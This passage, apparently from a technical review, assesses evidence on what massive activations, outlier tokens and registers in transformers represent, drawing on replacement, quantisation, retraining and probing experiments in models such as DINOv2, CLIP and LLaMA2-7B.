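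The replacement also leaves thousands of the outlier token's other coordinates unchanged. Any information about the input in those coordinates would survive, so the experiment provides little evidence for or against the hidden-carrier reading.

Normalisation usually shrinks the small entries of an outlier token to near zero. Zeroing the giant entries prevents this, so the next block receives the small entries at a much larger scale than usual. Some of the damage from zeroing may therefore come from this unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the constant.

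### Replacing whole vectors

Sun, Chen and colleagues also replaced entire vectors, in versions of DINOv2 trained with four register tokens. They averaged each register over 10,000 ImageNet images and used the averages in place of the real registers at the output of every layer. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly moved:

| Model size | Original | Registers fixed to their means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 81.9% | 81.7% |
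| Base | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Large | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Giant | 87.0% | 87.0% |

They did the same with three sizes of MAE, treating its single extra token as a register. Accuracy was unchanged to one decimal place.

This tests the hidden-carrier reading much better because it removes the whole input-specific part. Darcet and colleagues introduced registers as places where the network could store information about the whole image. If classification needed that information, holding the registers constant across inputs should have lowered accuracy.

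But the test covers only image classification. A classifier can get its information about the image from the class token or from the patches, so the registers might hold a redundant copy. The experiment also does not directly test outlier patches in models without registers. Sun, Chen and colleagues did test those, but they changed only the two largest entries, in the large version of CLIP. Accuracy fell substantially when they set the entries to zero and negligibly when they set them to their means.

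### What kind of bias

Massive activations act as biases inside attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues split each token's attention output into the part that came from the outlier tokens and the part that came from the other tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the outlier tokens' part was nearly identical for every receiving token and very similar across prompts.

A network may store a bias in the first token because every later token can attend to it, and in full stops and line breaks because they have little meaning to lose. The bias appears only after a few layers, perhaps because attention first has to copy the token's meaning to other positions.

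If the network builds outliers because it lacks a bias, then supplying one should make them unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in GPT-2 an extra key $k'$ and value $v'$, learned in training and independent of the text:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\; k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

Every token can attend to this extra pair as if it were one more token. The modified model predicted text as well as the standard one, but had no massive activations. Most of its attention went to the extra pair, even in the first layers. Another version, with a learned sink token at the start of each text instead, performed equally well but still developed massive activations.

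The team also tried three simpler biases, and none of them removed the large activations. One added a learned vector $v'$ to the attention output, which should have been enough if the network needed only a constant. Its failure is consistent with An and colleagues' evidence that the network needs to scale the attention output according to context. The extra pair $k'$, $v'$ allows such scaling because the weight on $v'$ depends on the query.

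Another variant fits this explanation less well. It set both $k'$ and $v'$ to zero, which gives the modified softmax that Kaul and colleagues used. The head can then scale down its output depending on context, yet large activations remained. These may be outlier dimensions, which are large at most tokens, rather than massive activations at one token. Kaul and colleagues found that outlier dimensions survive this change, and Sun, Chen and colleagues plotted only the ten largest activations per layer for this model, which isn't enough to distinguish the two.

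### Transplanting outliers between images

RegCache, a method by Kim and colleagues, moves outliers from one image to another. They searched 50,000 ImageNet training images for the 100 tokens with the largest activations, computed the keys and values of these tokens in the middle and later layers, and averaged them. When the network processes a new image, it receives 1 to 15 copies of this average as extra tokens to attend to. RegCache also deletes up to 10 of the new image's own outlier tokens.

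Simple 8-bit quantisation cuts CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.32% to 34.01%. RegCache, which inserts an average outlier token, raises it to 59.71%. Kim and colleagues also tested two simpler remedies. Inserting one randomly chosen outlier token gave 54.18%, and clipping the outliers to the average norm of the other tokens, without inserting anything, gave 47.29%.

The paper interprets the gap between 54.18% and 59.71% as evidence that a single outlier is less general than the average. But a random outlier from another image achieves 78% of the improvement, which suggests that individual outliers are largely interchangeable. Clipping achieves about half of the improvement without any shared vector.

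The transfer to seven other image collections also occurs in models other than CLIP. RegCache raised SigLIP2's accuracy on them by 21 to 56 percentage points and OpenCLIP's by 9 to 44. SigLIP, which loses less to quantisation, gained 0 to 12 points. Kim and colleagues also chose the number of inserted and deleted tokens without labels, by minimising the difference between the outputs of the quantised and unquantised networks. CLIP still reached 59.47%, so the result does not depend on tuning the method to ImageNet's categories.

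### Insertion or deletion?

RegCache both inserts and deletes tokens, so its overall accuracy does not show whether the transplanted vector helped. Kim and colleagues tested the steps separately, again with 8-bit quantisation:

| Change to the quantised model | SigLIP | SigLIP2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.71% | 26.04% |
| Insert the average | 74.37% | 23.82% |
| Delete the image's own outliers | 42.41% | 69.06% |
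| Insert and delete | 74.38% | 72.35% |
| Insert, and keep the outliers at 16 bits | 74.51% | 72.82% |
| Full precision | 76.05% | 78.47% |

Either step alone is worse than doing nothing in only half the cases, although the paper states this as a general result. In SigLIP, insertion alone gives almost all of the improvement. In SigLIP2, insertion alone lowers accuracy, while deletion alone gives 93% of the improvement. SigLIP2's large gain is therefore mostly evidence that its outliers interfere with quantisation, and very weak evidence that they share anything useful.

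Comparing deletion alone with deletion plus replacement is more informative. It resembles the choice in language models between setting a component to zero and setting it to its mean. Deleting SigLIP's outliers lowers its score to 42.41%, while replacing them with an average from other images raises it to 74.38%. SigLIP evidently depends on something in its outliers that outliers from other images can also provide. In SigLIP2, the same replacement adds only 3.3 points.

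In the 16-bit row, keeping the image's own outliers at higher precision instead of deleting them adds 0.13 points in SigLIP and 0.47 in SigLIP2. This is a rough estimate of what those outliers contribute beyond the average, so any image-specific information in the deleted tokens contributes less than half a point on this task.

### Why quantised accuracy is an indirect test

In SigLIP2, RegCache reduces the largest activation at the layer most sensitive to quantisation from 148.2 to 15.2, which makes the steps between 8-bit levels about ten times smaller. Any change that shrinks the range of activations has this benefit, whether or not the change is meaningful.

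The inserted copies seem to work by attracting attention that would otherwise go to the image's own tokens, which then do not grow as large. In SigLIP2, accuracy drops sharply if the copies are inserted only after the sensitive layer. If the copies supplied a concept that later layers needed, inserting them one layer late should matter less.

A direct test would make the same swap in an unquantised network and compare the average with an arbitrary vector that attracts as much attention. The closest results come from combining RegCache with better quantisation methods, which do little damage themselves. The best combination at 8 bits reaches 78.45% for SigLIP2, compared with 78.47% at full precision, and 68.10% for CLIP, compared with 68.32%. So replacing outliers with an average need not reduce accuracy much, although the method can delete very few tokens where deletion does harm.

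DINOv2 is an exception, because RegCache's averaged replacement raises the accuracy of the quantised Base version only from 19.20% to 22.34%. Outliers are still the main problem in this model, since treating them separately restores most of the accuracy. When combined with four better quantisation methods at 8 bits, RegCache lowered accuracy by about half a point on average.

Kim and colleagues note that DINOv2 is sensitive to quantisation in several layers, whereas the other models have one or two sensitive layers. With DINOv2, they also got better results by inserting the copies at a single layer than by continuing to insert them up to the last layer. This might be because the direction of DINOv2's outliers changes from layer to layer, so no single set of copies suits every layer, or because its outliers carry more information about the image. The experiment can't distinguish between these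 explanations, which is unfortunate because DINOv2 is the model for which Darcet and colleagues proposed the storage idea.

### Moving the outlier out of the image

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* also uses register neurons to move the outlier from the image patches to an extra token that starts as all zeros. None of the image patches then has an unusually large norm.

Moving the outlier does not reduce the networks' performance. In the large version of DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy stays at 86.3%, the score for segmentation (labelling every part of an image) rises from 48.2 to 49.1, and the error in estimating depth falls slightly. In OpenCLIP, all three measures stay the same or improve a little, but setting the register neurons to zero without moving the outlier reduces its ImageNet performance by about 20%.

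These results count against the version of the "no content" reading in which later layers use the outlier's position to tell where the background is. If they did, moving the outlier outside the image should hurt performance, particularly in segmentation. The outlier may well form on empty patches, but the network doesn't seem to need it there.

A misleading word written on an image can fool CLIP-like models into naming the word instead of the object. The study also moved outliers onto the patches containing the writing, which improved robustness to this attack by 43%. The shared component therefore hides what was previously in the token that receives it. Normalisation would give any sufficiently large vector the same effect.

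The extra token that holds the moved outlier gets its activations from the current image, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues used fixed averages. The token also attends to that image in later layers, so it could still collect information. The experiment shows that the model does not need the outlier in its original position, but does not test whether the model needs the outlier's content.

### Removing the component from a trained model

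Wang and colleagues removed the trigger for the outlier in LLaMA2-7B rather than the outlier itself. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 2, they subtracted each token's component along the one direction that sets off the jump in size. The high-norm tokens disappeared, but the model's final outputs had an abnormal scale, and it produced random text. This result agrees with the collapse after zeroing, but they show only one example and give no score.

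Shi and colleagues tried partial removal in Qwen3-4B. From the layer where massive activations emerge, they masked part of the first token's input to every attention block, setting to zero the coordinates with the largest normalisation weights. They then averaged the scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Share of coordinates masked | Masked only after fine-tuning | Masked during fine-tuning |
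| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.43 | 64.43 |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 30% | 64.88 | 64.73 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

Shi and colleagues argue that partial masking improves performance by making an overly rigid direction more flexible. The gains are at most half a point, and the method may not work for the reason they give. Masking the 70% of coordinates with the largest normalisation weights does no harm, so the remaining 30% are enough to keep the first token working. Masking the coordinates with the largest activations instead reduced performance substantially. Most of the coordinates they mask by weight are therefore probably not the ones that make the token an outlier.

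In the last row, the first token has no input, so it can no longer act as the attention sink that the network learned to use, and the score falls by 26.5 points. After a fairly short period of fine-tuning with the mask in place, the drop is only 2.2 points. Most of the damage therefore comes from removing something that the other weights had adapted to, and they can adapt to its absence.

The size of the loss also depends on the task. Shi and colleagues write that fully removing the sink consistently degrades performance. But when they fully masked it after fine-tuning the model on school mathematics, accuracy on the GSM8K test was 20.89%, compared with 20.26% without masking. On Math500, a harder test, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.3%.

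### Outliers and resistance to small perturbations

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose a different role for the constant. They argue that massive activations make adversarial attacks harder. These attacks make small, carefully chosen changes to an input to alter the network's answer.

Consider a neuron that switches on when $w\cdot x + b$ is positive, where $x$ is its input. The distance from $x$ to the switching point is

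$$\frac{|w\cdot x + b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

If one entry of $x$ is very large and the neuron gives it some weight, that entry dominates $w\cdot x$ and puts the neuron far from its switching point. A small change to the other entries then can't switch the neuron on or off. When few neurons are near their switching points, the network behaves almost like a linear function around each input.

To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues set the four or six largest activations to zero and counted how many predictions stayed the same under attack:

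| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Predictions unchanged by attack, before | Predictions unchanged by attack, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small vision transformer | 71.88% | 59.38% | 39.84% | 21.88% |
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | 63.48% | 25.98% | 59.38% | 1.95% |
| Pythia-160M | 41.21% | 21.09% | 6.64% | 0.98% |

Zeroing randomly chosen activations changed these numbers by at most about two points. The number of neurons close to their switching points also rose in all three models after the largest activations were removed.

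The results fit the theory, but accuracy fell along with robustness, so the model may have become less robust just because it was damaged. The experiment also did not test using the mean in place of zero. The theory predicts that the mean would preserve robustness, because the constant protects the neurons by being large, regardless of what it represents. The theory is in some tension with the claim in *Which the Eye Fears* that later blocks are nearly insensitive to the massive coordinates, since the constant can't protect a neuron that doesn't respond to it.

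Fahradyan and colleagues also found massive activations in networks without attention, including the image classifier ResNet18 and a simple network that recognizes handwritten digits, so attention sinks can't explain those activations. But a network that represents the whole input as one vector has no separate tokens, so its large entries are closer to outlier dimensions than to outlier tokens.

### Training models that never need it

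If a trained model collapses when the constant is removed, its weights rely on the constant, but another model might learn the same task without one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this with further versions of their 7-billion-parameter model, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how much the attention heads concentrate on sinks.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
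| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalisation, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A squashing function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head, fixed after training | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| A gate on each head, set by the current hidden vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
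| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changes to normalisation nearly eliminate the massive activations, but the attention sinks remain. With the squashing function, which limits each coordinate separately, the model still uses the first token as a stable reference point but marks it in some way other than the usual giant vector.

The gates give the model an explicit way to turn down a head's output. A gate that responds to the current hidden vector removes both the sinks and the massive activations, while a fixed gate removes neither. This strongly supports the idea that sinks let a model scale its attention according to context. The result is also consistent with the failure of constant biases in GPT-2.

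The last row shows sinks and massive activations separating in the opposite direction. If the model never has to make predictions from short contexts, most of its sinks disappear, but its largest activation grows tenfold. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words by letting them ignore distant ones.

None of these changes made the model noticeably worse at predicting text, though perplexity might miss a loss in some specific ability. All but the last row used the same text and training objective. If massive activations represented something a model has to learn about language, a change in normalisation would be unlikely to make them unnecessary. They look more like one solution to a problem that the standard design creates.

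### A constant with an identifiable effect

Some outlier dimensions are easier to interpret, such as those that push predictions towards frequent words in five of the eight language models that Macocco and colleagues examined. After the last layer, a model gives each word $w$ in its vocabulary a score:

$$\mathrm{score}(w) = h_k\,U_{k,w} + \sum_{j\neq k} h_j\,U_{j,w}$$

Here $h$ is the final hidden vector and $U$ is a matrix of learned weights. If coordinate $k$ has roughly the same large value in every context, the first term gives each word a roughly fixed bonus or penalty. If common words get the largest bonuses, the model has a sensible default guess, which the other coordinates can adjust to the context.

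This constant carries no information about the current text, but we can describe its effect and relate it to a fact about language. Massive activations have no such direct effect on the output, because late blocks cancel them before the model scores any words. They act only through the blocks in between, mostly by influencing where attention goes. So a constant can correspond to something outside the network, but researchers have to demonstrate this from its effects, and the effects found so far for outlier tokens concern the network's own operation.

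### Which readings survive

The built-in constant is the best supported of the four readings, at least for the few giant coordinates. Its simplest form, in which the network needs only a fixed addition to its attention output, does not hold. The experiments with GPT-2 and with gates indicate that the network uses a constant vector in amounts that vary with context.

The "no content" reading is still a plausible explanation of where outliers form in images, but it probably doesn't explain what information later layers get from them, because vision transformers work equally well when the outlier is outside the image.

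The hidden-carrier reading now looks somewhat less plausible. It predicts that performance will drop when an average replaces the whole vector, but doing this to registers causes almost no loss in ImageNet classification. However, none of these studies replaced entire outlier patches with their mean in an unquantised DINOv2 model and then tested segmentation, depth or image retrieval. The vectors could also contain information that isn't necessary for any of these tasks.

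The interventions don't test whether these features are universal across models, since all the transplants take place within one model. The retraining experiments do limit how universal the features could be, because whatever independently trained models share here depends on their having similar designs as well as similar data.

The collapse after zeroing is not evidence that the constant represents a concept, because a network can depend on a number that has no meaning. If a layer always receives the number 1,000, it might learn to subtract 1,000 before doing anything else, and removing the number would then ruin every output. To test whether a direction represents dogs, researchers would copy its value from a picture of a dog into the processing of a picture of a cat and check whether the network's answer moves towards "dog". In the corresponding test for massive activations, they replace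 the value on one input with its average over other inputs, and the answers stay the same.

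## What can be decoded from outlier tokens

Replacing an outlier token with its average shows whether a network needs the token's input-specific part for a given task, but not whether that part contains information. Researchers have tested this by training probes on outlier and register tokens, mainly in vision transformers. The probes recover a surprising amount of information, even from tokens that look almost identical across images.

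### The dispute over DINOv2

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of the largest DINOv2 model. From each image they picked one patch token at random, either an outlier or a normal one, and trained a classifier to name the image's category from that token alone. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the class token. They did this for 14 image collections, including these:

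| Collection | Normal patch | Outlier patch | Class token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Places205 (scenes) | 53.1% | 55.1% | 66.4% |
| Aircraft models | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car models | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Bird species | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Pet breeds | 47.8% | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 73.2% | 97.6% | 96.9% |

The outlier beat the normal patch in all 14 collections. Since outliers tend to fall on plain background, attention must have brought the information in them from the rest of the image.

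Local information was harder to decode from outliers than from normal patches. A probe predicted the patch's position in the image correctly for 22.8% of outliers and 41.7% of normal patches, and a probe that reconstructed the patch's pixels had an error of 25.23 for outliers and 18.38 for normal patches. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network discards local information about these patches and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

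Wang and colleagues inferred from the small angles between outliers that they "primarily contain no input information", whether local or global. They did not train a probe to check. The probe results contradict them, and a line of algebra shows why the similarity doesn't help their case. With an outlier split into $\mu + r(x)$ as before, a linear probe gives category $k$ the score

$$w_k\cdot v(x) + b_k = w_k\cdot r(x) + (w_k\cdot\mu + b_k)$$

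The part in brackets is the same for every image, so the probe's accuracy comes entirely from the input-specific part. If that part were noise, accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories would be about 0.1%. Fano's inequality, a standard bound in information theory, implies that 69% accuracy requires at least 6 bits of information about the category, out of the 10 needed to identify it with certainty.

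### How both measurements can be right

Lappe and Giese argue that the two teams measured different things correctly. Their evidence comes from the version of DINOv2 with registers.

The giant model's longest register has a mean cosine of 0.9989 because a few of its coordinates are very large. These coordinates can have little effect in the last attention block, because normalisation scales them down and the key and value matrices can give them little weight. A register could therefore look constant when measured by cosine and still pass on details of the image.

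To find out whether registers do pass on such details, Lappe and Giese examined the last attention block, where the class token collects information for the final summary. Leaving aside what the class token takes from itself, its attention output has two parts:

$$o = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}} a_i v_i \;+ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

where $a$ is an attention weight and $v$ a value vector. They measured how the class token divided its attention on photographs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. In the small and base models most of it went to patches, while the large and giant models favoured registers. The giant model varied a lot between images. For some it attended mainly to patches, and for others it almost ignored them.

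A large share of attention does not guarantee a large contribution, because the value vectors might be close to zero. So Lappe and Giese blocked attention to either the patches or the registers and compared the result with the normal output, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method compares how two representations arrange the same set of images. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables with one row per image, and subtract each column's mean. Then

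$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of images. CKA is 1 if the two tables give the same pattern of similarities, apart from overall scale, and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. The subtraction removes anything that is the same for all images, so CKA avoids the main problem with raw cosines.

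In the two smaller models, the output from patches alone matched the normal output almost perfectly. The match was much worse in larger models, and in the giant model the output from registers alone was closer to the normal output than the output from patches alone. For one photograph, the patches' contribution was nearly at right angles to the complete output, with a cosine of −0.0092, although most images were less extreme.

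A classification test supported the same conclusion. Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on the normal output for one image from each ImageNet category, then tested it on one new image per category, using the output from registers alone or from patches alone. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the classifier's top five. In the two larger models, the classifier did poorly on patches alone. However, it was trained only on the normal output, so it could fail on patch outputs that contain the category in a different form.

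### What the reconciliation leaves open

The 0.9989 figure is for one register, but the CKA and classification tests used all four. That register's norm is about ten times that of any other token, so the other three are much shorter vectors and may vary far more between images. They could supply most of the information that Lappe and Giese found.

The output from registers alone can also vary between images even when the registers do not, because the weights $a_j$ depend on the class token's query, which differs from image to image. Each attention head could mix four constant value vectors in different proportions for each image, and the mixture would carry information that the class token already had.

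This possibility is hard to dismiss, because Sun, Chen and colleagues fixed every register in the giant model to its mean without reducing ImageNet accuracy. If the class token relied on image-specific content in the registers, accuracy should have dropped.

Lappe and Giese found another possible source in the original giant model, which has no registers. In that model's last block, the class token's own vector, carried forward by the residual stream, contributes far more to the final output than the patches do. The vector is already close to its final form one layer earlier. So the class token can draw little information from the patches in the last layer simply because it already contains what the output needs.

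A cosine of 0.9989 is therefore compatible with rich content, and Darcet and colleagues' probes show that DINOv2's outlier patches have such content. Neither result shows that the class token gets its information from the near-constant register.

### When normalisation leaves the input-specific part readable

A probe can multiply a faint signal by any factor it likes, but the network's next block has to work with what normalisation gives it. Ignoring the small shift that ordinary layer normalisation also makes, coordinate $i$ of an outlier becomes

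$$\tilde v_i = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{w_i\,(\mu_i + r_i)}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $w_i$ is the learned weight for that coordinate. The division shrinks the shared component and the input-specific part equally, so only the weights can change the balance between them. If they are small where $\mu$ has its giant entries, the input-specific part makes up more of the token's vector, and if they are large there, it makes up even less.

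The weights can't simply undo the division, because they are the same for every token. A weight that scales up a coordinate for outliers also scales it up for normal tokens. The input-specific part can regain its size relative to other tokens only if it lies mainly in coordinates where normal tokens have small values.

The strength of the input-specific part after normalisation therefore depends on how long an outlier is compared with a normal token. Wang and colleagues found that outliers in DINOv2 were about 7.5 times as long. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest entries alone give the outlier a length of almost 3,000, roughly 230 times that of an ordinary vector. If the input-specific part were as long as a whole normal token, after normalisation it would have about 13% of a normal token's strength in DINOv2, but only 0.4% in LLaMA2-7B.

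Attention can partly make up for this. If a head attends to an outlier ten times as strongly as to a normal patch, a part with 13% strength contributes more than that patch does. In LLaMA2-7B, the head would have to attend to the outlier about 230 times as strongly, which is possible for a strong attention sink in a long text. But Sun, Chen and colleagues found that this model's outliers add very similar values to the attention output across prompts, so little of their variation reaches that output.

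Sun, Canziani and colleagues leave the learned weights out of their normalisation formula. The formula gives near-constant vectors for Llama and Qwen models, but the weights might restore the variation. Their finding about keys is better evidence, since keys are computed by applying both the weights and the key matrix. Within a head, the keys of outlier tokens usually occupy only one or two dimensions, although a typical head has around a hundred. They did not report the same measurement for values, which determine what other tokens receive from the outlier.

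Shi and colleagues argue that the learned weights in Qwen3-4B mostly amplify coordinates that are already dominant, the opposite of what Lappe and Giese saw in DINOv2. But Shi and colleagues' own masking experiment makes their claim doubtful, because masking up to 70% of coordinates by weight was harmless, while masking by activation was not. If the weights were largest on the dominant coordinates, both kinds of masking should have done damage.

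In language models, the most common outlier, the first token, also has much less to store, because the causal mask limits it to information about itself. A probe on its raw hidden vector might well identify the word, since that vector is a sum that still includes the word's original vector, but it could not identify the topic of the text. Outliers at later full stops could hold more, but neither of these two teams trained a probe on them. The near-constant vectors of language models are therefore weak evidence about DINOv2, where any patch can collect information from the whole image.

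### Probes in other vision models

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* repeated Darcet and colleagues' experiments on more models, with the top 2% of tokens by norm as outliers. For classification, it used 200,000 ImageNet images that each had at least one outlier:

| Model | Normal patch | Outlier patch | Class token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 giant | 50.04% | 68.33% | 81.56% |
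| OpenCLIP-B | 59.22% | 69.48% | 75.77% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.18% | 78.96% | 81.08% |
| DINOv2 small | 55.61% | 57.00% | 74.81% |
| Swin-S | 74.12% | 76.16% | 82.01% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.29% | 63.54% | 80.89% |

DeiT3 is a vision transformer trained on labelled images. Swin and PVT are hierarchical transformers, which merge patches into a coarser grid in later layers. They have no class token, so the last column uses the average of their patches.

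For DINOv2 giant, the outlier result is within a point of the original, but normal patches did much worse than in the original experiment. This widens the advantage of outliers on ImageNet from 3 points to 18. Outliers have an advantage of about 10 points in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, and almost none in DINOv2 small, as expected for a model without a separate group of very long tokens. In PVT-b2, outliers do worse than normal patches.

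The results for local information are less consistent. In DINOv2 giant, the position probe was correct for only 7.6% of outliers, compared with 45.5% of normal patches. In OpenCLIP-B, which the study presents as further confirmation, the probe was correct slightly more often for outliers (8.2%) than for normal patches (6.8%), but its errors were usually larger for outliers.

In PVT-b2, the probe located every outlier correctly, but this may be because the outlier is always in the same place. The model's final grid has 49 positions, so the top 2% is about one token per image. If the outlier never moved, a probe could score 100% by always predicting the same position, without using any spatial information in the token.

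The same study also tested whether registers add information that other tokens don't provide. It trained classifiers on the class token and the average patch, with and without the registers. Adding the registers changed accuracy by −0.16 points in DINOv2 small, −0.15 in base and +0.12 in large. Registers may encode the category, but they don't seem to contain any information about it that the other tokens lack.

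A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Darcet and colleagues probed tokens from the model's output, where no later block processes them. The probes' accuracies show that the outliers contain the information by that point, but probes alone can't show whether the class token ever retrieves it in an earlier layer.

Background tokens can also have large norms without holding most of the image information. Yu and Park (2026), in *Norm or Direction?*, compared two vision models that do not use standard attention. VMamba scans the image in four directions, and MambaOut uses convolutions, which combine neighbouring patches. In MambaOut, the tokens with the largest norms lie on the object, and the model classifies best when it uses only the top 5% by norm. In VMamba, the largest-norm tokens often lie in the background, and accuracy rises as tokens with smaller norms are added.

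Yu and Park then rescaled every token to length 1 and gave the tokens one at a time to each model's own classifier. Average accuracy was 52.5% for VMamba and 31.5% for MambaOut, so VMamba stores more information about the category in the direction of its tokens. These tokens may not be outliers in the usual sense, because their original lengths form one smooth distribution with no separate group at the top. But the results are a reason not to assume that a long background token holds a summary of the image.

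### Null codes

Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues proposed in *A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks*, a 2023 workshop paper, that such tokens mark places where there is nothing useful to see. They looked for sparse vectors, which have a few very large entries and many small ones, in three transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. In each network, the sparsest vectors had nearly the same pattern in every image and fell on backgrounds or large areas of uniform texture. In one of the transformers, a version of CLIP, the sparsest vectors from 500 images had an average pairwise correlation of 0.996. The averages for the other two transformers were 0.927 and 0.979, based on 24 images.

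Robinson and colleagues call the pattern a null code because it seems to represent the absence of features. They also suggest it acts as a mask, since normalisation would hide the rest of a background patch's content from the next block. Using the same few coordinates every time would leave the others free to describe the image. In the attention blocks, the query and key weights are more closely tuned to the code than the value weights are, which would make sense if the code mainly affects where attention goes.

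This is the best support so far for the "no content" reading, but it only concerns the shared component. A few huge entries can dominate a correlation, just as they can dominate cosine similarity. At a correlation of 0.996, the input-specific part can still be about 6% as long as the shared component. That is close to the estimate for DINOv2, where probes decoded plenty of information. Robinson and colleagues inferred that the pattern is independent of image features because it recurs, but they did not train probes on the input-specific part.

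A null code is also compatible with Darcet and colleagues' proposal that outlier tokens store information about the whole image. The shared component could hide the patch's local content while the input-specific part holds that information.

The exact location of an outlier seems to matter little. *Beyond Semantics* cut two overlapping crops from each of 1,000 images, shifted by a single patch, and compared the class token's attention in the area they shared. The patches there were identical, but the outliers often moved. In CLIP-L/14, attention to outliers shifted by an average of 4.4 patches between the crops, versus 1.3 for attention to other patches. If outliers mark empty patches, the network evidently marks only some of them, and a tiny change in the surroundings can change which ones.

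### What kind of information?

One 2026 study describes the content of outliers as global context, another as smooth properties of the scene, and a third as background texture.

*Beyond Semantics* used the shifted crops to sort the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of three CLIP models. A feature counted as context-dependent if its activation moved a lot between crops, and as stable if it stayed on the same image content. Between 15% and 32% of features were context-dependent. In CLIP-L/14, the context-dependent features had an average activation of 171.6 on outlier tokens and 2.7 on other tokens. *Beyond Semantics* concludes that they represent global information.

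That conclusion doesn't follow from the sorting alone. A feature that detects only the shared component would activate on every outlier and move whenever an outlier moves, so it would count as strongly context-dependent even though it contains no information about the image. Some of the features the study found may be like this. Its examples of context-dependent features have diffuse activations, and the images that activate them most strongly often have little in common.

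Removing each group of features gives a better idea of what it contains. The study subtracted one group at a time from the patch tokens and trained new probes to classify ImageNet images:

| Model | Nothing removed | Context-dependent features removed | Stable features removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP-B/16 | 74.82% | 75.54% | 64.86% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 80.82% | 81.28% | 78.30% |
| CLIP-L/14, larger images | 80.69% | 82.11% | 82.89% |

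Without the stable features, the probes still identified most images, so the rest of the representation contains a lot of information about the category. Some of that information may be in the part of the vectors that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which the subtraction leaves in place. Removing the context-dependent features slightly improved accuracy in all three models, so a classifier doesn't need them. Part of what was removed may have been a large constant that made classification harder.

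Registers are extra tokens that take over the outliers' role. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* that registers describe smooth properties of a scene, such as colour tone, lighting and rough layout. They ran trained OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models on 1,000 ImageNet images, treated each token's coordinates as a sequence, and measured how much of its variation was slow, or low-frequency. The registers had a larger slow share than either the class token or the average patch.

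But the order of coordinates in a hidden vector is unrelated to the layout of the image, so a vector can be smooth in this sense while describing fine detail. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the smoothness of the embedding, not of the image. They found that it correlates only moderately with low-frequency content in the pixels. When they used the registers to guide an image generator, its score on FID, an error measure for generated images, fell slightly, from 20.5 to 20.1. This suggests that registers contain useful information about the image, but that information could be about something other than lighting or layout.

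DINOv2's outliers must contain more than smooth scene properties. Darcet and colleagues' probe identified 79.1% of aircraft models from a single outlier. Colour tone and rough layout would hardly be enough for that, because aircraft models can differ in details such as the number of windows or the shape of the engines.

The same result is a problem for Varma and colleagues' proposal that outliers are a "texture sink", which collects texture and background structure and keeps it from interfering with the representation of objects. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on the outliers and registers of DINOv2-small. Gemma 3, a Google model that can describe images, then labelled each feature from the nine patches that activated it most. The labels for register features mostly named objects and other high-level concepts, while those for outlier features mostly named textures and backgrounds.

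Varma and colleagues also removed the five most active features from each kind of token. Removing register features reduced the cosine similarity between the original and altered representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for outlier features. They take this as evidence that registers contribute far more to the network. But removing the five least active register features reduced the similarity by almost as much, 47.05%, so the size of the reduction can't depend much on what the features mean.

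Part of it may come from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. To remove a feature, the team replaced the token with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and for registers the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals. This replacement could do serious harm even if no feature were removed. A control that uses the reconstruction with every feature kept would measure that harm.

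In a separate test, they found that replacing one register with its mean made almost no difference, but replacing two cut the similarity by about half. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues, in which fixing all four registers of the small model to their means lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The teams measured different outcomes and may have averaged differently, but the network can hardly depend on the registers' content as much as the first result suggests and as little as the second does.

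Varma and colleagues caution that they analysed only one layer of one small model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* reports that the output tokens with the largest norms in that model do not fall on redundant patches.

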